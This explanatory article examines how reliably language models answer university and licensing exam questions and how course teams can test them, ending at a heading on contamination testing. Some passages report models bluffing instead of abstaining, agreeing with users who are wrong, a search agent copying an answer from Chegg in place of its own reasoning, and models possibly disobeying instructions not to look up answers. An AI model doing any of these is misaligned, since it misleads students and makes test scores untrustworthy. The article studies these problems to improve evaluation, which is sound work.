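# Can language models answer course exam questions reliably enough for education, and how should their accuracy be tested?

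## What it means for a language model to pass a course exam

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces answers in words. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is an LLM with a conversation interface. University students ask chatbots questions set in their courses, and researchers test models more systematically by giving them a whole exam, marking the answers and publishing the percentage score. Many of these exams consist of multiple-choice questions (MCQs), which are quick to mark because they list the possible answers. A lecturer can't decide from a score of 85% alone whether students should rely on the model for a particular course.

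People interpret exam results with human candidates in mind. Forty questions can represent a whole syllabus because a student who can answer the hard ones can normally answer the easy ones and explain both. That inference does not work as well for LLMs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, calls the abilities of current systems "jagged": a system that solves graduate-level science problems may still make basic factual errors, and adding an irrelevant sentence to a maths problem can considerably reduce its accuracy.

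### How a model produces an answer, and why the answer can be false

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting how passages from an enormous body of text continue. In post-training, they adjust the weights further using example answers, ratings from people, or automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics, where software can verify the result. When a student types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Reasoning systems, which are now mainstream, write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before the answer, and this has raised scores on hard mathematics and science in particular. Some chatbots can also search the web, but the basic procedure does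 not include looking up the answer in a table of verified facts.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation goes through an easier task, in which a model only has to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that for a base model, meaning one fresh from pre-training, the two error rates are tied together, roughly as follows:

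$$\text{error rate when generating} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}$$

Sorting is easy where the text has a pattern, as with spelling, but close to hopeless where it has none, as with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss university courses, but a convention that a lecturer introduced on a single slide seems more like a birthday than like spelling.

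Post-training removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because of how people grade language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses when uncertain will outscore an equally able model that abstains. An ordinary four-option exam creates the same incentive, because a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and a blank earns nothing.

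*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a mathematical proof that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and the other is the effect of training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The paper also cites evidence that larger models' confidence tracks their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false items. However, students using a chat window usually don't see that confidence data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users trust incorrect outputs because they sound fluent and confident.

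### One question taken apart

Raimondi, Giallorenzo and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Affordably Fine-tuned LLMs Provide Better Answers to Course-specific MCQs*, tested models on 162 questions about programming languages at the University of Bologna, mainly to study the effect of training a small model further on a textbook. One question in their dataset asks about the origin of types, the categories such as "integer" or "true/false value" into which a programming language sorts its data. The question, called the stem, is followed by four options. The answer key, the official list of correct options, gives b, which fits the history of types in logic. The other three are distractors, wrong options written to look plausible.

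There is a good case that b is right for types in logic. Bertrand Russell introduced them in 1903 to deal with contradictions in set theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* (2006). The best known contradiction concerns the class of all classes that do not belong to themselves, which belongs to itself exactly when it doesn't. Russell's types prevent this paradox by excluding the sentence that generates it.

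A well-read student could object in the case of types in programming languages. *Several Types of Types in Programming Languages* (Martini, 2015) examines early documents and finds that the idea developed largely independently of logic. A 1956 FORTRAN manual distinguishes integers from floating-point numbers, but it calls them "modes" and never uses "type" in the technical sense. The technical term appears in the report on Algol 58, and Martini finds no evidence that the logicians' term influenced its use there. At this stage, types determined how the compiler laid out memory and which machine operations it used. They were explicitly connected to logic years later. Martini is also a co-author of the textbook used in the Bologna study.

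Suppose one of the wrong options had credited types to the practical needs of compilers. A model that chose it would lose the mark, although a historian of computing might agree with the model. The answer key determines the mark, and it follows the reading of the question that the course teaches. A course-specific question is written for a particular course, and its correct answer may depend on that course's content, definitions and conventions. Published studies can use the label loosely. Only 15% of the 162 Bologna questions, about 24, come from the course itself, and Raimondi and colleagues do not say whether the question on types is one of them.

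Once there is a key, the usual score is simple. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions asked:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions asked}}$$

A model's exam score depends on what counts as a correct answer and on how many questions it was asked. Of the Bologna items, 19 have more than one keyed answer, and a model got the mark for matching any one of them, though a stricter examiner might have required them all. A score can also rest on very few questions. *Large Language Models for Education* (Raimondi, 2023), an earlier Bologna thesis, reported that ChatGPT answered 68% of questions correctly overall (41 of 60) and 80% in computer security (8 of 10), so a single question moved the security score by ten percentage points. (The thesis's text gives 60 questions for each subject, but its results add up to 60 across all three.)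 The models it compared are now outdated, but a new model's score on ten questions would be just as sensitive to a single answer.

### Why a course exam is a different test

Most of the well-known scores come from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers share to compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models score over 90% on one of these, MMLU, which has undergraduate-level questions on subjects from chemistry to law. Such scores don't establish that models can reliably pass undergraduate exams, because the same report warns of an "evaluation gap" between performance on these tests and performance in use. The report gives contamination as one cause. Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so a model may have been trained on them, and most developers neither track nor disclose whether it was.

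Licensing and certification exams are closer to a course exam because candidates pass or fail. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) covers 30 professional exams for software testers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, passed 27, with scores ranging from 60% to 95.7%. An examining body sets its pass mark to decide who has learned enough to practise. Passing with 70% may be fine for a junior tester who can ask colleagues, but a student who looks up answers with a model that scored 70% would get wrong answers to about 30% of similar questions.

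These exams also rest on a syllabus shared by many candidates and training providers, so plenty of people have written about the definitions they use. A course exam, by contrast, may use definitions that exist in only one set of slides. Its lecturer may use a symbol differently from the textbook, want the answer that follows from the simplified model taught in week five, or allow several correct options per question without saying how many. The exam may have thirty questions in all, and the answers are often unpublished. Contamination is less likely when this material is not public, which makes the score more trustworthy, but the model may never have seen the conventions that the answer key depends on.

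Difficulty in the ordinary sense is becoming less of an obstacle for language models. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested a range of models on assignment questions in Python programming and game theory. The models scored close to the maximum on Python questions at every level of difficulty, but only on the easy questions in game theory. Earlier models did worse on the medium and hard game theory questions, and accuracy rose clearly with model capability. That trend is likely to continue. It is much less clear that more capable models will get better at guessing a course's unpublished conventions unless someone gives them the course materials.

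### Three uses with different demands

How much this matters depends on how students will use the system, and "using a chatbot for the course" can mean at least three different things.

The narrowest use is checking whether an option the student has chosen is right. The model's verdict has to agree with the course's key on the questions students bring, which are probably the harder ones. With a bank of 60 questions and a model that is 95% accurate, three verdicts will be wrong, and the student may not be able to tell which three from the wording. A usable signal of doubt would therefore be very useful. The student has also usually mentioned an answer already, and models have some tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. An exam run in which the model sees only the stem and the options doesn't test for this.

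When a student who is revising asks for an explanation, the reasons must also be true, use the course's definitions and make clear why the tempting wrong option fails. In the earlier item on types, a chatbot might choose b and add that the designers of Algol borrowed the idea from Russell. The answer would get full marks, but the student would learn a historical claim that Martini's documents don't support.

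A model that tutors in conversation has to work out what the student has misunderstood, decide how much to reveal, and stay accurate over many turns. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutors, tests subject expertise, understanding of the student (whether the model can verify, locate and correct an error in a student's solution) and the quality of the model's guidance. Models with high solving accuracy often did poorly on the teaching side, and models specialised for teaching lost some of their ability to solve problems. *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (2025) reports a starker gap for one model, CogVLM2, which scored 97.27 on solving science questions but only 2.30 as a tutor, on a rubric where clear and engaging explanations earned a 4 or 5. Another LLM, playing the student, gave the tutoring score, so it is weak evidence, and the models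 are old. Still, the paper's conclusion that some ability to solve problems is necessary but not sufficient for good tutoring fits with what Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found across a much larger and more recent literature in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*. They point out that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often withholds it and asks a guiding question.

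### From the right option to a student who has learned something

Between a model's exam score and any benefit to a student there are several steps, each of which can fail even when the one before it has gone well:

1. The model picks the correct option.
2. The explanation it gives for that option is correct.
3. The student understands the explanation, or notices what is wrong with it.
4. Later, without the chatbot, the student can answer questions on the same material.

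A language model's exam score measures only how often it chooses the correct answer. The marker compares letters with a key, so the score doesn't measure the quality of the model's explanations. The test also involves no students, so it can't establish whether the model helps them prepare for the exam that matters to the course, which they will sit alone.

The third step differs a little from the others because it can repair an earlier failure. A student who notices that the chatbot's account of Algol is wrong has lost nothing and may have learned something. But noticing the error requires some of the knowledge the student was asking the chatbot for, so this safeguard is probably weakest for the students who rely on the chatbot most.

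A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a model often picks the wrong option on a course's questions and the answer key is sound, the model is a poor checker for that course and its explanations will often defend the wrong answer. A high score removes that objection but doesn't show how the model affects what students do and learn, which researchers have examined much less often. Adak and colleagues order the evidence on tutoring systems from the quality of single responses, through the student's subsequent behaviour and learning, to transfer, which means using what one has learned on new problems. Of the 88 studies they coded, 77 evaluated the system's teaching quality in some way, and 34 measured any later outcome for a learner or a task. From the studies with human learners, they conclude that LLM tutors can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured,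 how much students engage and how the researchers measure learning.

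## How education studies run exam tests and what scores they report

Most published exam scores for language models come from a simple procedure. A researcher pastes existing multiple-choice questions into a chatbot, marks its answers against the answer key and reports the percentage correct. The researcher usually then compares this score with the exam's pass mark or with the scores of students who sat the same paper.

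Cho and Sekaran (2026), in *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance on the United Kingdom Neurology Specialty*, followed this procedure closely. On 17 April 2026 they gave ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the same 83 official sample questions for the exam that UK doctors take during specialist training in neurology. They entered each question in a new chat so that earlier questions couldn't influence the answer. They asked for the single best answer and an explanation of no more than 200 words. ChatGPT and Gemini each got 78 right (94.0%) and Claude got 66 (79.5%). The pass mark for the full exam in 2025 was 55.5%. Cho and Sekaran recorded the explanations but scored only the chosen options.

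Asking a model each exam question once takes little time or money, marking the answers takes no judgement, and anyone who has the questions can repeat the test. The test also resembles what a student does when pasting in a question and taking the first answer. But it gives only one sample of the model's output on one set of questions, so a lecturer in another subject can't tell from it how the same model would do on a different exam. Pooling many such tests is one way to find out how much the scores vary.

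### Forty-one biomedical studies pooled

In *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions*, a meta-analysis, Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026) statistically pooled results from separate studies. They searched seven databases for work published between January 2022 and 5 August 2025 and found 1,862 records across medicine, dentistry and allied health. Of these, 41 studies of biomedical subjects met their criteria. The questions had to be in English with a single best answer, and the models had to be commercial ones without special prompting or extra training. Where researchers had run a test several times, Cheverko and colleagues used only the first run, partly because it is closest to how students use a chatbot. The 41 studies gave 207 accuracy figures, since one study could contribute several results, for instance for different models.

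Many of the tests were small. They ranged from 5 to 2,377 questions, with a mean of 87 and a median of 31. On a 31-question test, one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

Pooled accuracy for OpenAI's models rose from 59.3% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to 81.9% for GPT-4 and 90.1% for the group from GPT-4o to o1. The figures for other companies' models are based on fewer results. They were 86.2% for Claude 3 to 3.7, 86.0% for DeepSeek R1, 75.5% for Google's Gemini series and 69.4% for Microsoft Copilot. All of these models are now old.

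The average for the GPT-4o to o1 group plausibly lies between 88.0% and 91.9% (the 95% confidence interval). This range is narrow because it describes an average over many question sets. A lecturer who tried one of these models on a new exam should expect a much wider spread. In earlier studies that Cheverko and colleagues cite, GPT-4 scored from 50% to 92% in physiology and from 62% to 100% in gross anatomy.

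To explain the spread in scores, they ran a meta-regression, which tests whether characteristics of the studies predict the scores. The version of the OpenAI model explained 54.9% of the variance (the abstract gives 56%). They also tested four other characteristics: whether a study included other kinds of question, such as ones with images; whether the stems contained a clinical case; where the questions came from; and how likely it was that a model could find them online. None of these explained more than 3% of the variance, and none was statistically significant.

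I would be tempted to conclude that the source of the questions hardly matters, but the evidence for that is weak.

 

When a paper did not say whether its questions were online, Cheverko and colleagues inferred it from context and excluded unclear cases from that analysis. Roughly 45% of the variance remains unexplained.

One of their figures invites misreading. The regression gives an odds ratio of 6.36 between the GPT-4o to o1 group and GPT-3/3.5, and the paper describes the newer models as more than six times as likely to answer correctly. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the pooled percentages give almost the same ratio:

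$$\frac{0.901/0.099}{0.593/0.407} \approx 6.2$$

Accuracy rose from 59% to 90%, or by a factor of about one and a half. The change looks larger when measured by errors, which fell from about 41 in every 100 questions to about 10.

Cheverko and colleagues did not assess the quality of the 41 studies because they judged that the usual instruments for medical education research did not fit this kind of test. That is understandable, but it limits what the 90% can support. Pooling averages out chance errors but does not remove a flaw that many of the studies share, such as using questions that were already in the models' training data. The paper also gives GPT-3/3.5 a pooled accuracy of 83% in the anatomical sciences, then states that these models reached at most 65% in every discipline, and does not resolve the inconsistency.

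### Scores on real course exams

Much of the pooled material comes from licensing-style questions and commercial question banks. Fewer studies have used exams that a university's own students took. *When AI models take the exam* (Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in January and February 2025 on the final exams of four clinical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain. Course staff had written the questions in Spanish, with four options each. Each model took every exam twice, one to seven days apart, and the study compared the results with 442 exam scores from third- and fourth-year medical students.

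The exams used negative marking, in which a wrong answer loses points and a blank does not. The mark out of 10 was

$$\text{score} = (\text{correct} - R \times \text{wrong}) \times \frac{10}{\text{questions}}$$

with a penalty *R* of 0.33 in neurology and cardiovascular medicine and 0.25 in the other two courses.

| Course | Student mean | Best student | Model mean | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
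| Infectious diseases | 4.28 | 7.85 | 9.43 | 8.75–9.88 |
| Neurology | 7.32 | 9.73 | 9.30 | 8.80–9.87 |
| Respiratory medicine | 5.78 | 8.70 | 7.90 | 7.46–9.04 |
| Cardiovascular medicine | 5.28 | 8.15 | 8.55 | 8.09–9.11 |

Overall, the models averaged 8.75 and the students 5.76. In both neurology and respiratory medicine, the best student still beat every model except OpenAI's o1. The conditions were not quite equal, since the models had no time limit, and Gemini and Copilot skipped the image questions in the cardiovascular exam.

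These marks include a deduction *R* for each wrong answer, so they are not percentages of correct answers. A model that answers every question and gets a share *p* right scores 10 × (*p* − *R*(1 − *p*)). The models' average of 7.90 in respiratory medicine therefore corresponds to about 83% correct, and a student who relied on the models for that course would have received a wrong answer to about one question in six.

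The prompt described the penalty and asked the models to omit an answer if unsure, but none left a question blank. Answering everything was reasonable, because a blind guess among four options gains one point a quarter of the time and loses *R* points otherwise. The average is roughly zero when *R* is 0.33 and a small gain when *R* is 0.25. The penalty gave the models no reason to abstain, so the result is little evidence of whether they could have identified which of their answers were doubtful.

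Scores were much lower in computer science. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 57 exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. They drew 200 at random from the multiple-choice and short-answer questions and put each to the models five times, with and without an instruction to work step by step. On the multiple-choice questions, the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 56.7% and 61.5%. Random guessing would have scored 28%, and two much smaller models did little or no better than that.

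Accuracy also varied widely between topics, which the average does not show. Both larger models scored 65% to 80% on arrays and linked lists, but only 34% to 40% on amortised analysis, which works out the average time per operation over a long sequence of operations. Some of the errors may be due to mistranslation, because GPT-4 translated the questions from Hebrew and the researchers checked the translations only briefly.

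Arranz (2026), in *Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested eight models during 2025 on 100 questions from an introductory course at the University of the Philippines. Instructors had written the questions for earlier quizzes and exams and had never put them online. ChatGPT 5 averaged 79.0 over three runs, Gemini 2.5 78.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.3. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 70.7, three older models scored between 65 and 67, and Gemini 1.0, from 2023, scored 50.7. The 100 students in the comparison averaged 68.5, with scores from 29 to 95.

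All three studies tested GPT-4o, so they show how roughly the same product performs on different exams. It scored 57% in data structures and 67% in mining engineering, and its marks on the four Spanish medical exams correspond to about 80% to 97% correct. The prompts, languages and exact versions also differed, so the subject can't account for the whole spread. Even so, a data structures lecturer relying on the biomedical average of 90% would have badly overestimated the model's accuracy on that exam.

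Students also face questions without answer options, such as the Python and game theory assignments described earlier. The near-maximum Python scores and rising game theory scores in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* come from ten models released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and February 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model answered every question ten times. Software ran the Python code against test cases, and people marked the game theory answers with the official rubric.

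The remaining wrong Python answers often had sound core logic but broke a condition of the task, for example by importing a library that the assignment did not allow. Wrong game theory answers tended to contain plausible but faulty reasoning, which is harder for a beginner to spot than code that fails a test.

### Two course studies from 2024

The widest study of university courses is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) assembled 5,579 questions in English and French from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. About 62% were multiple-choice and the rest called for written answers. They asked each question with eight prompting strategies and took the most common answer. With this method, GPT-4 averaged 65.8% and GPT-3.5 averaged 52.2%. GPT-4 scored 55.9%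 when asked directly.

GPT-4 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of its eight attempts. Borges and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit for a user who knows enough to recognise the right answer among several. A student who can't do that gets accuracy closer to the majority-vote score.

They also counted how many courses GPT-4 would pass, which depended heavily on the pass mark. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored at least 50% in 89% of the courses, at least 60% in 68% and at least 70% in only 38%, so any claim that a model "passes most courses" needs to include the pass mark.

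In the same year, Hersh and Fultz Hollis, in *Results and implications for generative AI*, compared six models with 139 students in an online biomedical informatics course at Oregon Health & Science University. The course had ten quizzes of ten multiple-choice questions each and a final exam of 33 short-answer questions, which 51 of the students took. They conclude that all six models scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles of the students on both the quizzes and the final.

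Their figures support this for the quizzes, where the models averaged 81 to 88 and the students' 50th and 75th percentiles were 81 and 90. The final exam results were more mixed, with ChatGPT Plus scoring 76, the students' 25th percentile, and Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus scoring 91, just above the 75th. Hersh and Fultz Hollis also point out that the students may have used generative AI themselves. Any study that takes its student scores from unsupervised work done after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 has the same problem, because its human baseline may include chatbot answers.

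### Beating the average student

Comparisons with students make scores easier to interpret, because a score of 79% could be above or below the class average. They also matter for exam security, since students could cheat by using a model that outperforms most of the class. For a student who wants to check an answer, however, the error rate is more useful than the rank. ChatGPT 5 placed at the 84th percentile in mining engineering but still got 21 of the 100 questions wrong.

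A model's usefulness as a study aid also depends on whether it gets the same questions wrong as students do. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* (Wojtas, Pak and Górski, 2026) found that models were less accurate on the questions that human candidates found harder. The study tested five models between December 2025 and February 2026 on 240 questions from the national exam for specialists in anaesthesiology and intensive care. The models were 87.4% accurate on questions that at least half of the candidates answered correctly, and 66.3% accurate on those that most candidates got wrong. A model with the same overall score would be a better study aid if it failed only on questions that students find easy.

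These candidates were doctors, so the exact figures may not carry over to undergraduates. But Borges and colleagues found a similar pattern on bachelor's questions, where GPT-4's accuracy was 38% lower on those instructors rated "very hard" than on those rated "very easy". If students mostly bring a chatbot the questions they can't answer, they will see more errors than the overall score suggests. A course team can check this on its own exam by scoring the model separately on the questions most students missed.

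### Old models in new papers

The models in a newly published study can be years old. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* (Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2 between August and December 2023. It was published on 19 May 2026, nearly two and a half years after data collection ended. On 335 questions from a study guide for trainee radiation oncologists, the models scored 62%, 81% and 52% respectively on the first attempt.

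*Artificial intelligence in medical education* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) compares two versions of ChatGPT with 41 students at Dankook University in South Korea, who took a real final exam in preventive medicine and psychiatry in August 2023. On the 49 text-only questions, ChatGPT 3.5 got 28 right and ChatGPT 4.0 got 43, while the students averaged 29.5. The methods section gives the exam date but not when the researchers tested the models.

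Kim and colleagues then repeated every question that a model got wrong, and the scores rose to 40 and 46, which they take as a sign of "excellent learning ability". A simpler explanation is that the models got a second try at their wrong answers and kept all their correct ones. When Bertschmann and colleagues repeated the whole test five times, answers changed in both directions. Between the first and second attempts, GPT-3.5 went from wrong to right on 20 questions and from right to wrong on 29. A student without the answer key can't retry only the wrong answers, because they don't know which ones are wrong.

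How much the delay matters depends on how quickly models improve. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* tested successive models on the same exams. On one exam, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, scored 61.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 76.2% and the larger Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 88.8%. An old low score is therefore poor evidence that a current model would fail, but an old high score holds up better, provided that the student has access to a model at least as capable as the one tested.

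Results can be published quickly. Cho and Sekaran published theirs on 10 July 2026, less than three months after their test. But even the models they tested are no longer new, so a course team that needs a current figure will usually have to run its own test.

### The newest scores

Results from the second half of 2026 cover newer models, but few of them come from ordinary university courses. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a newspaper's test of AI systems on South Korea's university entrance exam. A paid version of Claude, running Opus 5.5, got all 74 English reading and mathematics questions right. The free version of Perplexity got 71. Free ChatGPT answered all 28 English questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. A reporter ran the test, and settings and tool use differed between the systems, so the results don't establish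 a ranking. They do suggest that a student on a free plan may get much worse answers than a lecturer would expect from the best published score.

Models still make many errors on harder exams. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* appeared in November 2026 but covers models from 2025, tested on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. GPT-5 scored highest, at 79.9%. About 40% of the questions depended on a figure, and the odds of a correct answer were 70% lower on these than on the others. Many exam studies, including those by Bertschmann and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, leave such questions out, so their scores don't apply to a course whose exam is full of diagrams.

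*Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) tested language models on three multiple-choice statistics exams. Grok 4.3 had the highest overall score, 78.1%, and Gemini 2.0 had the lowest, 54.8%. One of the exams, a graduate-level one, had only eight multiple-choice questions.

*Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question* (September 2026) reports the widest gap between models. On 1,053 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%, while DeepSeek's two configurations scored 98.4% and 99.8%. General ability is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. DeepSeek's training may have covered Chinese professional standards more thoroughly, or it may have included these preparation questions.

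| When | Exam | Questions | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested December 2025 – February 2026 | Polish anaesthesiology specialists | 240 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6%, ChatGPT 5.2 82.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.3% |
| Tested 17 April 2026 | UK neurology sample questions | 83 | ChatGPT 5.5 94.0%, Gemini Pro 94.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 79.5% |
| Published August 2026 | Three statistics exams | not pooled here | Grok 4.3 78.1%, Gemini 2.0 54.8% |
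| Published September 2026 | Chinese radiation oncology preparation | 1,053 | DeepSeek 98.4% and 99.8%, GPT-5.4 66.1%, GPT-4o 56.7% |
| Published November 2026 | Iranian doctoral entrance, engineering | 433 | GPT-5 79.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.4%, Grok 4 71.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.3% |
| Published 20 November 2026 | South Korean university entrance | 74 | Claude Opus 5.5 100%, Perplexity (free) 95.9%, ChatGPT (free) 81.1% |

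The companies' ranking changes from row to row, so a lecturer can't choose a model for a course based on which one scored highest elsewhere. Models that get high marks can also make false statements. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, also from September 2026, reports that four models approached or exceeded the usual pass marks but hallucinated often enough to be a concern for students working without supervision.

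### What the papers leave out

To make exam studies easier to compare and repeat, Cheverko and colleagues ask researchers to report the model version, the date of the test and how they checked the quality of their data. They also ask how the questions were selected, where they came from and whether they were available online. They suggest a common reporting standard, like the CONSORT-AI guidelines for clinical trials. Studies should also report the number of runs and the model's settings, especially temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words.

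| Study | Model version | Test date | Settings | Runs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues | Product names | January–February 2025 | Chat defaults | 2 | Four course finals |
| Gabay and colleagues | Dated versions of the two larger models | Not given | Temperature and length limit | 5 | Course exams, 2001–2018 |
| Arranz | Product names | 2025 | Chat interface | 3 | Unpublished course questions |
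| Kim and colleagues | "3.5" and "4.0" | Not in the methods | Chat, private mode | 1, then a retry of errors | Course final, August 2023 |
| Hersh and Fultz Hollis | Product names | Day and hour for each model | Chat interface | 1 | Quizzes and final of one course |
| Bertschmann and colleagues | Product names | August–December 2023 | Chat, no added prompt | 5 | Free public study guide |
| Wojtas and colleagues | Product names | December 2025 – February 2026 | Temperature near zero | 1 | Two national exam sessions |
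| Cho and Sekaran | No number for Gemini | 17 April 2026 | Thinking mode for two models | 1 | Public sample questions |

The most common weakness is identifying a model only by its product name. "Copilot" or "Gemini Pro" can refer to different models at different times, and a company may update a model without changing its name. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* lists GPT-4 Turbo twice, once under a general name and once under a name with a date, and the two entries differ by five percentage points on one exam (72.5% and 67.5%). Chance could explain the difference, but a reader who saw only the name "GPT-4 Turbo" wouldn't know about it. Hersh and Fultz Hollis give exact test dates, which at least let readers work out which version was probably in use.

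A single run can estimate a model's overall score well, but it can't show which answers change between runs. In the study by Bertschmann and colleagues, GPT-4's total stayed between 80% and 82% over five attempts, yet it gave the same answer all five times on only 79% of the questions. Someone who asks one of the other questions once sees only one of the answers GPT-4 might give.

Even a detailed paper can leave basic facts about its test missing or unclear. In their main text, Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues give marks to two decimal places but not the number of questions in each exam. Arranz describes the prompt, the three runs and the origin of the questions, but is inconsistent about when a new chat began. The methods section describes a new chat for each run, with a prompt that asks for the answers to "all of the following questions", whereas the limitations section describes a new chat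 for each question. The model would have seen up to 100 questions at once in the first case and only one in the second, so another researcher could not repeat the test without asking which method Arranz used.

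## Choosing and checking the exam questions

A course team that wants to measure how accurately models answer its own exam has to choose and check the questions before running any model. The questions should resemble those on the exam, the model should not have already seen them with their answers, the answer key should be correct, and the wording should be clear without giving the answer away. A fault in any of these can change a model's score by more than the difference between two good models' scores.

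### Matching the questions to the course

The easiest set to assemble is whatever past questions come to hand, but then the score depends on an accidental mix of topics. Suppose that a model, like the larger ones in the Tel Aviv study, does much better on linked lists than on amortised analysis, getting 70% on the first and 37% on the second. A test with equal numbers of both gives 53.5%, and a test with nine list questions for every question on amortised analysis gives 66.7%. The figure that applies to the course is the weighted average

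$$\text{course accuracy} = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on topic $k$ and $w_k$ is that topic's share of the real exam.

One way to match the exam's mix of questions is to draw a grid. The rows are the course's topics, and the columns are types of thinking, such as recalling a definition, applying a method to a new case, doing a calculation, or reading a figure. The team picks questions at random for each cell, in proportion to that cell's share of the exam. If it has past results, it should also match the share of questions that most students missed, since models tend to do worse on those.

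A small topic may need extra questions to give a usable figure, and the team can add them as long as it weights the results afterwards. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in the public benchmark MMLU. More than 9% of those questions had errors, but they estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark, whose subjects differ in size.

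Awkward questions, such as those with figures, are the most likely to be left out. Cheverko and colleagues, for example, used text-only results wherever a study reported them separately. If a model gets 90% on text questions and 60% on figure questions, and figure questions make up 40% of a course's exam, its accuracy on that exam is 78%. Leaving out the figure questions would overstate its accuracy by 12 points.

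A question with a picture doesn't always test whether the model can read the picture. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, a study of the Spanish exam for specialist medical training, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found that two models did about as well without the images as with them. It helps to mark which questions can't be answered without the figure.

The set should also include questions that depend on local conventions. Gema and colleagues criticise MMLU's law and accounting questions for assuming US rules without saying so. This is a flaw in a public benchmark because readers can't tell which country's rules apply. Students taking a course know which rules apply, but may paste a question into a chatbot without mentioning them. The team should therefore keep such questions as students see them and report the model's accuracy on them separately.

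### How a model may already know the answers

Training on published questions is only one way contamination can happen. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways information about the answers can reach a model. The course examples below are illustrations.

| Route | How it could happen on a course | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A student uploads last year's paper to a flashcard site, and a developer trains on the site | Keeping the questions unpublished |
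| Derivative | The question is private, but the lecturer based it on a published case | Recording each question's source; combining several sources in one question |
| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction, but the outcome appeared before the model's training ended | Using outcomes that were still unknown at that date |
| Distributional | The question is new but follows a very common template | Changing names and numbers and comparing the scores |
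| Acquired | The chatbot finds the paper and its answers online during the test | Switching off web access and reading the log |

Keeping the exam questions private prevents only direct exposure to them. How much indirect exposure matters depends on what the score is meant to show. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets the model reach the score without using the ability claimed. Training on the textbook doesn't matter if students will use the chatbot to check textbook exercises, but it does if the team wants to claim that the model can reason through unfamiliar cases. Memorised questions are a problem for either claim, because next year's students will ask different ones.

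Web search has made the last route common. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search the web repeatedly before answering. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. In one case, another system, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answer on the homework site Chegg and abandoned its own reasoning to adopt it.

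Wang and colleagues estimate that this inflates scores by up to 4%. The effect is much smaller than the 60% because a model would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. A course team can avoid the problem by testing with search switched off. But if students will have search switched on, it is more relevant to test with it on, using questions that are nowhere online. Telling the model not to look up the answers isn't enough, as Angulo and colleagues point out, because the model might not comply.

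### Testing for contamination

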